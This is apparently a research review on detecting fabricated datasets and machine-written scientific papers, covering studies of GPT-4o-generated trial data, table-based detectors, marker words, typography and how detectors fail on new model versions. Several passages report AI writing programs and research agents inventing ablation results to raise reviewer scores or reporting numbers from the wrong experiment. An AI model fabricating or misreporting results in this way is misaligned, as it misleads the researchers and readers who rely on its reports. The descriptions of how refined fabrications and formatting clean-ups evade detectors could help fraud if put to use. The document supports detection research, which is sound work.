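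If a program calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the year of the visit, the age will be a year too high for anyone whose birthday comes later in the year than the visit. That is about half of all patients if both dates are random. If a program fills two columns independently for 300 patients, their correlation will be between −0.1 and 0.1 about 92% of the time. A weak correlation is evidence of fabrication only if the two quantities are strongly related in real patients. Wjst and Wilkinson disagreed about whether sight before and after surgery is related in this way.

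The team then customised GPT-4o with detailed instructions based on the faults they had found, and used it to produce 12 more datasets. The same number of tests found 14 marks (4.6%), which is 29.3 percentage points lower than in the first batch (95% confidence interval 23.5 to 35.1). Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic. The others still had suspicious distribution shapes or other problems.

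Both batches came from the same underlying model. The detection rate fell because the fabricators had told the model more about what genuine data look like, so fabricated data can become harder to detect even without a new generator. This result also weakens Wilkinson's reassurance about unskilled fraudsters. Although the customised version took expertise to build, using such a tool might take very little.

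The makers of the refined files fitted them to particular tests, much as traders who know Benford's law can fit their declarations to it, so passing those tests is weak evidence that the files would pass others. Wjst was by then a co-author, so the fabricators were working with the examiners, and the instructions drew on the results of the first examination. An examiner using different tests might have caught some of the four datasets that passed.

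It is also hard to judge how well the tests worked on the eight datasets that failed, because the false positive rate is unknown. All 24 datasets were fabricated, and the reported results include no genuine trial data that went through the same tests. If each test wrongly flags 5% of genuine data, as significance tests often do by design, genuine datasets would have produced about 15 marks in 304 tests, one more than the refined ones did. At that rate, if the tests were independent and passing required a clean result on all 25 or so, only about 27% of genuine datasets would pass, or three in 12.

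On those assumptions, genuine trials would have done no better than the refined fabrications. The assumptions may well be wrong, because a test for mismatched names should almost never flag real patients. Running the tests on a dozen real eye trials would have shown whether they are, and without that comparison the eight failures can't count as successful detections.

The sample is also small. Four passes in 12 datasets are compatible with a true pass rate of about 10% to 65%. That range assumes the datasets were independent, though they all came from one customised tool and covered three invented studies in one branch of medicine.

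### Relationships between columns in newer models

Two studies of synthetic data for legitimate uses provide the missing comparison with real patients, though neither tested whether the data would fool a forensic examiner. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025) used GPT-4o to generate data on surgical patients and compared it with VitalDB, a dataset of real patients. The generated data closely matched VitalDB when the prompt included summary statistics from it.

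Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, looked more closely at relationships between variables and used newer models. They calculated summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real Japanese hospital records of patients with hip fractures. In September 2026 they gave the statistics to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and asked each for a file of 1,000 synthetic patients. They asked for clinically plausible relationships but did not provide any correlations.

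Gemini's means were on average 0.001 standard deviations from the real ones it had been given, compared with 0.027 for Claude's and 0.164 for GPT's. Gemini also matched the numbers of men and women exactly. Two genuine samples of 1,000 patients from the same hospitals would typically differ by about 0.036 standard deviations, so an examiner who knew where the averages came from would find Gemini's close agreement suspicious, but nobody else would.

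The relationships that the researchers had not supplied were much less accurate:

| Correlation between | Real records | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Wait for rehabilitation and wait for surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |
| Independence at admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |

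Rehabilitation and length of stay were almost uncorrelated in Claude's file, the same kind of flaw that exposed the GPT-4o files as fabricated. Patients who stay longer normally receive more sessions, so a doctor would find this odd even without a reference dataset. Claude's file also contained 24 patients with more rehabilitation than their time in hospital allowed, even by a generous limit, while the real sample contained none. Most of the other errors in the table made relationships stronger than they are in real patients. A formula fitted to Claude's file explained 63% of the variation in its patients' independence at discharge, compared with 26% for the real records. A test that looked only for missing correlations would not detect these overly strong relationships.

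Gemini's errors would be harder to use as evidence. Its correlation of 0.837 is clearly different from 0.729 in a file this large, but a genuine hospital with different discharge habits might also have a correlation of 0.837. An examiner would need to know how much such correlations vary between hospitals before treating the difference as a sign of fabrication.

All three files also had no missing values, which Wjst had treated in 2023 as proof of fabrication. The real sample had none either, because Momosaki and colleagues had excluded 11,713 of 23,843 otherwise eligible records for incomplete data. A complete file can therefore be genuine if someone has cleaned it, so an examiner would need to see the uncleaned records.

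The results suggest that the traces in generated patient data have partly shifted from obvious gaps to relationships of the wrong strength. The results don't show how much of this change is due to newer models, because the prompt asked for plausible relationships and each model produced only one file.

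## Fabricated results tables in machine-written papers

*TAB-AUDIT*, a March 2026 study from Monash University, tested whether a paper's tables alone can reveal that a language model invented its results. Readers usually have only the published tables, which may contain a few dozen averages. They can't compare columns of individual records or check dates against the calendar, as an examiner with a file of patient records can.

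The Monash researchers chose experimental papers on language technology, a field that relies on tables for much of its evidence. They collected 1,012 human-written papers that had appeared online within the previous month, so that the language models in the study were unlikely to have trained on them. They then had GPT-4o write 976 papers. For each, they gave it abstracts from a cluster of related papers and asked it to find a research gap, propose an idea and write a complete paper, including results tables. Nobody ran any experiments, so the results are made up. A separate test set contained 197 papers by GPT-5.2 and 203 human-written papers on similar topics.

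Because the two groups match in field and date, a detector can't succeed just by recognising an unusual topic or an outdated format. The "human" label is less reliable, because authors in this field were already using language models by 2026, so some of the recent papers may contain machine-written tables.

Fabricated tables are hard to recognise by eye. Three computer science doctoral students judged 25 tables from each group without seeing the surrounding papers, and their AUROC was 0.66.

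### Comparing a table's wording with its digits

The study's main measure uses a second language model, the observer, which scores tables but does not write them. A program makes two copies of each table. One copy keeps the title, headings and row labels but has a placeholder instead of each number. The other keeps only the numbers, split into single digits, so that 72.4 becomes "7 2 . 4". The observer computes the perplexity (PPL) of each copy, and the measure is

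f = sign(d) × ln(1 + |d|), where d = PPL(digits) − PPL(wording).

Suppose the wording of a genuine table has a perplexity of 8 and its digits have a perplexity of 9. Then d is 1 and f is ln 2, or 0.69. If a fabricated table's wording also has a perplexity of 8 but its digits have a perplexity of 14, d is 6 and f is ln 7, or 1.95. The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating, and the sign of f shows which copy was harder to predict.

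The researchers reasoned that a language model can easily copy the headings of a typical results table but has no experiment to supply the numbers. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) give one reason to expect invented digits to differ from measured ones. They tested six open models on mathematical problems whose answers contained all ten digits equally often. The models produced too many small digits, which are the most common in training text. In Mistral-7B, the model whose results they show in detail, the bias was even stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. This suggests that a model falls back on digits common in its training text when it lacks the correct number, which is the case for every result in an invented table.

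The gap between wording and digits was a weak sign by itself. The researchers trained simple classifiers on one group of features at a time and tested them on GPT-4o's papers. The ranges below cover three observers.

| Information the classifier used | AUROC on GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|
| Gap between wording and digits | 0.637–0.794 |
| Perplexity of the wording | 0.838–0.853 |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.863–0.890 |
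| Shape of the table, such as its numbers of rows and columns | 0.963 |

A classifier using only the shape of the tables, not their digits, caught 85% of the fabricated papers at a false positive rate of 4.9%. One fabricated table in the study has two rows and four numbers, while the human example is a longer list of statistics about a collection of texts. The classifier may have learned that GPT-4o writes small tables comparing a new method with an old one, whereas people also publish other kinds. A table's size depends partly on what the prompt asks for, so this sign is not specific to invented results.

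Table size may also have affected the perplexities. A language model usually predicts the start of a sequence worst, because it has little context there, so short tables tend to have a higher perplexity in both copies. The researchers subtracted one perplexity from the other to cancel such shared influences. The difference separated the papers less well than either perplexity did alone, which suggests that some of the information lost in the subtraction concerned length or topic rather than fabrication.

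### Numbers that are too regular

The researchers also measured simpler signs that need no observer, comparing the human tables with those from GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen and Llama 3.1.

| Average across tables | Human | GPT-4o | Qwen | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value's share of the numbers | 11% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% | 45% | 56% |
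| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Rows where one number is the difference of two others | 50% | 24% | 19% | 21% |

Real authors who improve a score from 71.6 to 73.9 often print the gain of 2.3 beside it. Fabricated tables contained such matching differences about half as often as real ones, as the last row of the table shows. They also had fewer decimal places on average, and the number of places varied less from table to table.

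On each of the four signs, all three generators differ from the human tables in the same direction, so the signs aren't quirks of GPT-4o. None is strong enough to judge a single table. For the first, second and fourth signs, the generator closest to the human tables differed from them by about 0.6 standard deviations, which would give each sign an AUROC of about 0.66 if the values were normally distributed.

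Three of these signs may also depend on table size. In a table with four different numbers, each number makes up 25% of the entries, so the table appears more repetitive than the human average even though nothing repeats. A column of two different numbers always rises or falls, while a column of different numbers in random order does so a third of the time if it has three numbers and a twelfth of the time if it has four. In a longer row, one number is more likely to equal the difference of two others. Comparing tables of the same size would show how much of the over-regularity comes from fabrication.

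The favourite numbers that Ansari found in tuned models may also cause repetition. They are hard to suppress. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that usually picked 42 answered 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42. But a preference that appears in single answers may not carry over to tables, which are series of numbers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that tuned models tend to avoid repeating themselves when asked for ten random numbers at once.

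### What happened with GPT-5.2

The full detector combined the perplexities, the table shapes and the simpler signs. The researchers took the median of each feature over all the tables in a paper and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on these medians. Two detectors designed for prose did much worse on GPT-4o's tables. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.683, and a version of DetectGPT had 0.397, which is worse than guessing.

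The researchers chose each threshold to flag 5% of a small set of human papers. The actual false positive rates in the tests below ranged from 3.0% to 7.4%.

| Detector | AUROC, GPT-4o | AUROC, GPT-5.2 | Caught, GPT-4o | Caught, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 0.987 | 0.883 | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.986 | 0.825 | 85.6% | 6.1% |
| Logistic regression, perplexities only | 0.884 | 0.855 | 37.4% | 17.3% |

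The random forest still ranked most GPT-5.2 papers above most human ones, but few scored as high as the most suspicious human papers. Its false positive rate was 5.4% in both tests, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the drop. If 50 of 1,000 submissions came from GPT-5.2, this detector would flag about 11 of them, along with about 51 human ones.

The perplexities lasted better than table shape and the simpler signs. In the two logistic regressions, which use a weighted sum of the features, adding table shape and the simpler signs to the perplexities greatly improved detection with GPT-4o but worsened it with GPT-5.2. The perplexities lost little of their ability to rank papers, and with Llama as the observer their AUROC rose slightly, from 0.866 to 0.881. If GPT-5.2 writes larger tables, as the published examples suggest, the perplexities must have measured something besides table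 length.

The comparison of simpler signs did not include GPT-5.2, but *TAB-AUDIT* reproduces one of that model's papers in full. That paper describes a system for extracting medical relationships from English and Turkish text. In its table of running times, the times for the two stages add up to the printed total in all four rows. Its accuracy scores, given to three decimal places, still rise steadily from the first method to the last in both languages. This progression is weak evidence of fabrication, because real authors also tend to list their best method last.

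The researchers tested whether retraining helps on the two open models, Llama and Qwen, using only perplexities. With GPT-2 as the observer, a detector trained on GPT-4o's papers caught 38% of Llama's papers and 49% of Qwen's. Detectors trained on each model's own papers caught 65% and 68%, so retraining recovered a good part of the loss. The researchers did not train a detector on GPT-5.2's papers, which would be the direct way to find out whether the trace had moved or shrunk.

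The same experiment gives some reason to think GPT-5.2 still left a trace. The detector trained on Llama's papers caught 63.5% of GPT-5.2's, nearly three times the share the random forest caught, at a false positive rate of 4.3%. But this was one of nine combinations of training source and observer, and others did far worse. The combination that worked best on GPT-4o's papers had an AUROC of only 0.638 on GPT-5.2's. The false positive rates are also consistent with a test on just 47 human papers, in which 4.3% would be two papers.

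Detection rates also varied between experiments. Perplexity detectors of the same design, trained on GPT-4o's papers with GPT-2 as the observer, caught 17% of GPT-5.2's papers in the main test and 45% in this one, at nearly the same false positive rate. The two tests used different training sets and human papers. The fall from 93.3% to 21.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how much fainter the trace became, and one newer model isn't enough to establish a trend. OpenAI has released more models since GPT-5.2.

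In the other comparison, simple prompting, the researchers asked a model for a results table on a given topic without having it write a paper around the table. The detector's AUROC was 0.973. The researchers interpret this as evidence that tables from full papers are more realistic. That fits the GPT-5.2 result but not GPT-4o's full papers, which the main detector separated slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.987. The sample size is uncertain because the study gives it as 20 tables in one place and 398 in another.

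The researchers then scored 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 main proceedings of ACL, a leading language technology conference. The detector flagged 17 of them, or 1.2%. A threshold that flags 5% of genuine papers would flag about 73 even if none were fabricated, so the result is not evidence of fabrication at the conference. The low count suggests that published conference papers score lower than the recent papers used to set the threshold. Papers from another field, with different kinds of tables, could score higher and produce many false alarms.

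### Papers with some real results

Every fabricated paper in the study came from a model with no results. A program that runs experiments and writes them up can mix real and invented results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing program that often invented ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, when an automated reviewer asked for more of them. Its review score went up. Telling the program not to invent data didn't reliably stop this unless it also had enough real results to report.

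Taking the median of each feature over a paper's tables makes a few fabricated tables hard to detect among genuine ones. If one table in five is fabricated, the median is still the value from a genuine table or close to it. The Monash researchers acknowledge that this method can dilute the evidence from a single suspicious table.

Other errors produce no unusual digits. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. They found 53 results without proper support, 47 of which matched values in the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value came from the baseline that the method was supposed to beat. A detector that looks for invented digits is unlikely to catch such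 a number, because a real experiment produced it.

Fabricated results can also come from a program, without a language model choosing the digits. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined 144 AI-written papers together with their code and classed 21.2% of 6,978 claims as fabricated. The most common type was an experiment that differed from its description, often because the code contained fixed or simulated values. In one case, the code set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5%. The noise came from an ordinary random number generator, so the digits would not show a language model's preferences. Finding the fabrication required examining the code.

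## Scientific writing across successive language models

Many researchers with real results use a language model to write or polish their papers. In these papers, the traces are in the prose, and researchers first measured them on a large scale by counting words.

### Marker words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. It calculates the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, using 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed. It then extends a straight line through each word's shares for 2021 and 2022 to estimate what its share would have been in 2024 without language models. It leaves out 2023 because models might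 already have affected that year's abstracts.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. For common words, the difference between the actual and expected shares of abstracts is more informative than the ratio. The share containing "potential", for example, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

Vocabulary also shifted before language models. "Zika" reached 40 times its expected share in 2017, and words about COVID surged from 2020. Those words were about new topics, whereas nearly all the excess words in 2024 were stylistic. Kobak and colleagues counted 379 of these style words, two-thirds of them verbs.

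If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, at least 5.2% of abstracts probably went through a model. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list raises this minimum. A list of 291 rare marker words gave 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. The researchers concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The figure was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 41% for computational papers from China, though part of this gap may exist because native speakers are better at noticing and deleting a model's odd words.

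The method estimates model use across a whole body of literature and can't identify which abstracts a model edited. If the projection is right, about 27 of every 28 abstracts that contained "delves" in 2024 would not have contained it without language models, but most abstracts that a model edited don't contain the word. A word count also can't distinguish a "delves" written by a model from one written by a person who picked up the word from models.

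The 13.5% is also too low because some edited abstracts would have contained a marker word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for this. If a share p of texts would have contained a word without models and a share q now does, then the share that went through a model is at least

(q − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a minimum of 25% for the share edited by models, compared with 17% from the excess alone. This minimum equals the true share if every model-edited text contains the word, so the researchers looked for word lists long enough that nearly every such text would contain at least one entry. They estimated that models had helped with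 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers that month.

These estimates are sensitive to the projection, especially for long texts, which often contain a marker word by chance. If 97.8% of papers contain a word from the list and the expected share is 80%, the formula gives 89%. If people's own habits have since raised the expected share to 90%, it gives 78%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be copying the models' words or avoiding them, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. They believe both are small compared with direct editing by models.

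### What happened to the words

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta, gave an early warning about fixed word lists. It found that several marker words became much rarer in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of machine writing, while others, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises this warning. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025. Authors may have been deleting the word, or newer models may have been producing it less.

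Evidence from Korean journals suggests that changes in the models account for a good part of the shift in vocabulary. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared the journals' vocabulary with text from five models. The words that had receded by 2026, including the Korean for "emphasize" and "explore", were those that GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, used most. The words still rising were those that models from 2026 produce. Authors who were only avoiding notorious words would have no reason to adopt words typical of newer models. The study acknowledges that it chose the receding words for their extreme frequency in 2024, and that extremes tend to fall back anyway, which weakens the comparison. It also warns that a word list from 2024 would underestimate LLM use in 2026.

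A fall in marker words can therefore mean that fewer authors use models or that models add fewer of these words. If half of all papers had help from a model and used marker words at three times the normal rate, the average rate would double. It would also double if every paper had help and used them at twice the normal rate. To separate the two explanations, Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched 207,111 astronomy papers for ones that a model had certainly helped to write. They found 392 whose authors disclosed this help.

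The excess of marker words in model-assisted prose fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026, while the estimated share of assisted papers rose. Saad and Ting put that share at 54% for 2025. Their estimate rose to as much as 80% under other assumptions about how people would have written without models, and it stayed at or above 36% when they also varied the calibration and the requirement that adoption can only rise. Only 0.81% of the papers from 2025 disclosed any model use. Those disclosures mostly mention grammar or language editing, so the papers that include them may not represent papers in which a model drafted whole passages.

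Language models also leave traces in scientific writing beyond particular words, and removing "delve" from a draft would not erase them. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined four collections of abstracts and found longer words, less deeply nested sentences and less variation between sentences after 2022. The changes were strongest in papers about AI but occurred across the sciences.

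### Typographic signs

Punctuation and layout have become more revealing with newer models. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) described each text with 97 surface measurements, such as the share of quotation marks that are curly, the kinds of dash, and the symbols chatbots use to mark bold text and headings. They trained a random forest on these measurements, using human-written forum posts and stories as well as output from 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.950 for Fast-DetectGPT, which needs a language model to score each text.

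Spacing and line breaks provided much of the evidence. Without them the average fell to 0.889, but the trend across models became clearer:

| Model | Released | Typography without spacing (AUROC) | Fast-DetectGPT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.727 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 0.973 | 0.894 |

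The typographic trace grew stronger while the trace in word probabilities weakened. Instruction tuning is one likely cause. In five model families, the average AUROC without spacing was 0.771 for base versions and 0.917 for tuned ones. This fits the earlier evidence that tuning makes a model's prose less like human writing.

Typographic habits also differ between older and newer models. A detector trained on text from GPT-4o mini had an AUROC of at least 0.848 on every later flagship model, but at most 0.682 on models from before 2024. Zhang and colleagues think that companies' tuning methods have converged on a shared formatting style.

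The signs are easy to lose, however. According to Zhang and colleagues, a simple formatting clean-up largely defeats their detector, and a journal's typesetting could accidentally have a similar effect. Processing can also create false signs. When Nakajima and Mizuno collected published abstracts to study detectors, the human texts had straight quotation marks and two hyphens for a dash because publishing and indexing had simplified them, while the models' rewrites had curly quotation marks and real dashes. A detector could have scored well just by recognising the simplified characters, so the researchers converted all the texts to the plain forms. The human posts in *SurfacePrint* also passed through websites and dataset builders, which may explain some of its high scores.

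### Four thousand abstracts and 23 versions

Researchers who study published papers rarely know which texts a model edited, let alone which model. Nakajima and Mizuno controlled both by having 23 model versions each rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts, published between 2009 and 2018 in the multidisciplinary journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The versions were released between June 2023 and August 2026, fourteen by OpenAI, four by Meta and five by Alibaba. Each model first reduced an abstract to a list of points and then expanded the list into a new abstract, which kept most of the content but replaced much of the wording.

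For each detector, the researchers further trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on human abstracts and rewrites of them. They used about 3,200 papers for training and 800 others for testing, and set the threshold to flag 1% of abstracts from a third group. These conditions favour the detector because it trains on the same kind of text it later classifies. Of four public detectors without such training, the best caught a median of only 4.3% of a version's rewrites.

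The main experiment compared four ways of maintaining a detector, each using rewrites from only one company.

| Rewrites used for training | Share of rewrites caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| The version being judged | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Earlier versions only | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
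| The company's earliest version in the study, with no updates | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions, but 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

The third row describes the usual situation of a journal, which receives manuscripts written with a new model before anyone has trained a detector on it. The median in that row for the 18 unproblematic versions was 95.4%. Detectors trained on earlier versions still caught 94.7% of rewrites by Qwen3 and 99.2% of those by Llama 4, even though both models had new architectures.

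A simpler detector, which only compares how often words occur in human and machine sentences, also failed on both models. After training on earlier versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Even with a more lenient threshold that allowed a 5% false positive rate, the RoBERTa detectors caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

### Vocabulary distance as an early warning

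The researchers also trained a detector on each of the 23 versions and tested it on all of them. How well a detector worked on another model depended more on whether the two models were of the same generation than on whether they had the same maker. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out at about the same time. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, although OpenAI made both models.

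Differences in vocabulary largely account for this pattern. For each version, Nakajima and Mizuno calculated what share of all the words in its rewrites each word made up. They compared two versions' shares, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

D(P‖M) is the average of log₂(a word's share in P / its share in M) over words drawn from P. The divergence is 0 when two models use every word in the same proportion and 1 when they have no words in common. Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". If one writes "show" 75% of the time and the other 25%, M is 50% for each word and the divergence is 0.19.

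For each of the 253 pairs of versions, the researchers trained a detector on each version, tested it on the other, and averaged the two detection rates. The rank correlation between this average and the divergence in vocabulary was −0.85, meaning that detection tended to be worse when the vocabularies differed more. The correlation was still −0.80 after they allowed for the time between releases, different makers and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that earlier detectors missed, were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

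Nakajima and Mizuno therefore suggest using the divergence as an early warning, because measuring it requires only a sample of a new model's rewrites. But someone with that sample could also run the existing detector on it and count how many rewrites it catches. The divergence is more useful as a first check when running the detector costs money or when many models appear at once. The data include only two collapses, so it's also unclear how large a divergence should cause alarm.

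Detectors can also fail on older models. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The study includes 104 pairs of versions from the same company. In 41 of them, a detector built on the newer version missed more than half of the older version's rewrites, which is nearly as many as the 47 in which a detector built on the older version did that badly on the newer one. A journal that replaced its old training data with text from the latest model could therefore miss machine-rewritten manuscripts from a year or two before, some of which may still be under review.

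### One detector or 23

An institution could cover every version by running 23 specialised detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them does. Each detector wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts. If these errors were independent, the full set would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, of human abstracts. The errors partly overlap, and the measured rate was 11.9%.

The alternative is the single detector mentioned earlier, which was trained on rewrites from all 23 versions. Its median miss rate across the versions was only 2.8%, and it flagged 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Its training set contained one rewrite per paper, so only about 140 were by Muse-Glimmer. Training it on all the available rewrites did not improve this result on average. It then missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and the figure varied from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the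 researchers divided the papers between training and testing.

A third design did better than this single detector. The researchers kept the 23 specialised detectors but raised their thresholds until together they flagged about 1% of human abstracts. In the last column below, 100 of the 1,000 submitted abstracts are Muse-Glimmer rewrites, and people wrote the other 900.

| Design | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Flags among 1,000 submissions |
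|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 98.6% | 99 correct, 107 false |
| 23 detectors, joint threshold | 1.1% | 83.6% | 84 correct, 10 false |
| One detector for all versions | 0.8% | 66.2% | 66 correct, 7 false |

The jointly adjusted set of detectors missed half as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites as the single detector, at almost the same false positive rate. About half of the single detector's misses therefore came from its design rather than from a lack of evidence in the text. A detector trained only on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of the rewrites, so the remaining misses came from covering 23 versions under one limit on false positives.

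### Pangram on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites per version and 5,000 human abstracts to Pangram, the commercial detector that the NeurIPS conference used to screen one group of submissions in 2026. They tested version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired at the end of September. The detector labels a text as fully machine-generated, machine-assisted or fully human, and they counted a rewrite as missed only if it was labelled fully human.

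Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Across the 23 versions, this share had no significant relation to release date, so age doesn't explain the results in general. But GPT-5 had been available for about a year by then and Muse-Glimmer for less than two months, so Pangram's maker had had much more time to collect GPT-5's text.

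Vocabulary distance from earlier models is also only a limited warning that a detector will miss a new model's text. In these figures, GPT-5's rewrites differed sharply from those of earlier models, but Pangram caught them most often. The distance matters only if the detector has not yet been trained on the new model's text.

Pangram's misses can't be compared fairly with those of the researchers' own detectors, because its false positive rate was 0.02%, a fiftieth of theirs. A more lenient threshold might have caught more rewrites, but Pangram as sold would have passed four in five Muse-Glimmer rewrites as human. Misses also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

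### Newer models as writers and as detectors

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 model versions from seven families, using news, stories, medical answers, social media posts and academic papers. Among companies' updates, Anthropic's update to Claude Haiku reduced detection the most. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 on the March 2024 version to 0.65 on the October version. On academic papers, it fell from 0.94 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

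Another detector, RADAR, which is trained to recognise machine-written text even after rewording, improved from 0.67 to 0.82 on the same academic papers, so the newer Haiku's academic text had not simply become more human. Other updates did not lower detection scores. For example, Fast-DetectGPT did slightly better on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 than on Qwen1.5. Small differences in *EvoBench* mean little, because it included only 150 machine-written examples of each kind of text per version.

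Yu and colleagues also tested whether training a detector on a model family's first version improves its detection of later versions. For GPT-4, this raised the AUROC on a later version from 0.81 to 0.86, but for GPT-4o the gains were only about 0.01. Nakajima and Mizuno's results with frozen detectors suggest that such training might help only until the family's vocabulary changes abruptly.

General-purpose language models can also detect machine-generated text without special training. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from three generations write 1,000 texts each and then judge one another's texts, along with 1,000 written by people. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

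| Generation of the detector | Average F1 score | Human texts wrongly flagged | Misses on 2023–24 models | Misses on 2024–25 models | Misses on 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 22.8% | 13.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 | 52.5% | 36.5% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 93.1% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The newest detectors missed about twice as many texts by the newest models as by older ones, but they still caught 87% of the newest models' texts. The oldest detectors called most texts human, regardless of who or what had written them. In this comparison, detectors improved much faster than machine text became harder to recognise. Models were not consistently better at judging their own writing. Four did significantly better on their own texts than on those of other models from the same generation, and three did significantly worse.

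The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The human texts came from a public dataset that had existed for about two years, and the newest models' training data may have included some of them. The oldest generation also consisted of only two models. A false positive rate of 3.6% is still too high for screening manuscripts, since about 32 of every 900 honest authors would be wrongly accused.

### How much retraining repairs

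*EvoBench* and Yuan and colleagues both found that text from newer models tends to be somewhat harder to detect, though not in every model family. Nakajima and Mizuno tested more versions in order of release and found no steady decline. Detectors trained on past versions worked on most releases but missed about three-quarters of GPT-5's rewrites and nearly all of Muse-Glimmer's. A detector's results on the last few models are therefore a poor guide to its results on the next, and we can't tell from its age alone whether it still works.

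Both collapses disappeared when the researchers trained a detector on the new version. To check that the results didn't depend on one way of using a model, they repeated the experiment on 500 abstracts with two simpler prompts. The table gives the share of rewrites caught, with the false positive rate again set at 1%.

| Request to the model | GPT-5, before retraining | GPT-5, after | Muse-Glimmer, before retraining | Muse-Glimmer, after |
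|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condense to points, then expand | 10.2% | 99.0% | 2.6% | 84.6% |
| Rewrite in academic language | 5.8% | 93.7% | 15.3% | 77.1% |
| Improve clarity and coherence | 7.9% | 95.1% | 7.1% | 75.3% |

Retraining recovered most of the loss in every case. Some of the remaining loss was due to the small number of training examples. When trained on eight times as many papers, the detector for Muse-Glimmer's condensed and expanded abstracts caught 97.4% of them, up from 84.6%. The researchers did not repeat the two simpler requests at that scale.

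The rest has more to do with the kind of editing than with newer models. When the models were asked only to improve clarity and coherence, detectors trained on the version they judged caught a median of 75.9% across all 23 versions, probably because more of the author's wording survived. Muse-Glimmer was very close to that median, and GPT-5 was well above it.

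## Commercial text detectors and imitation of an author's style

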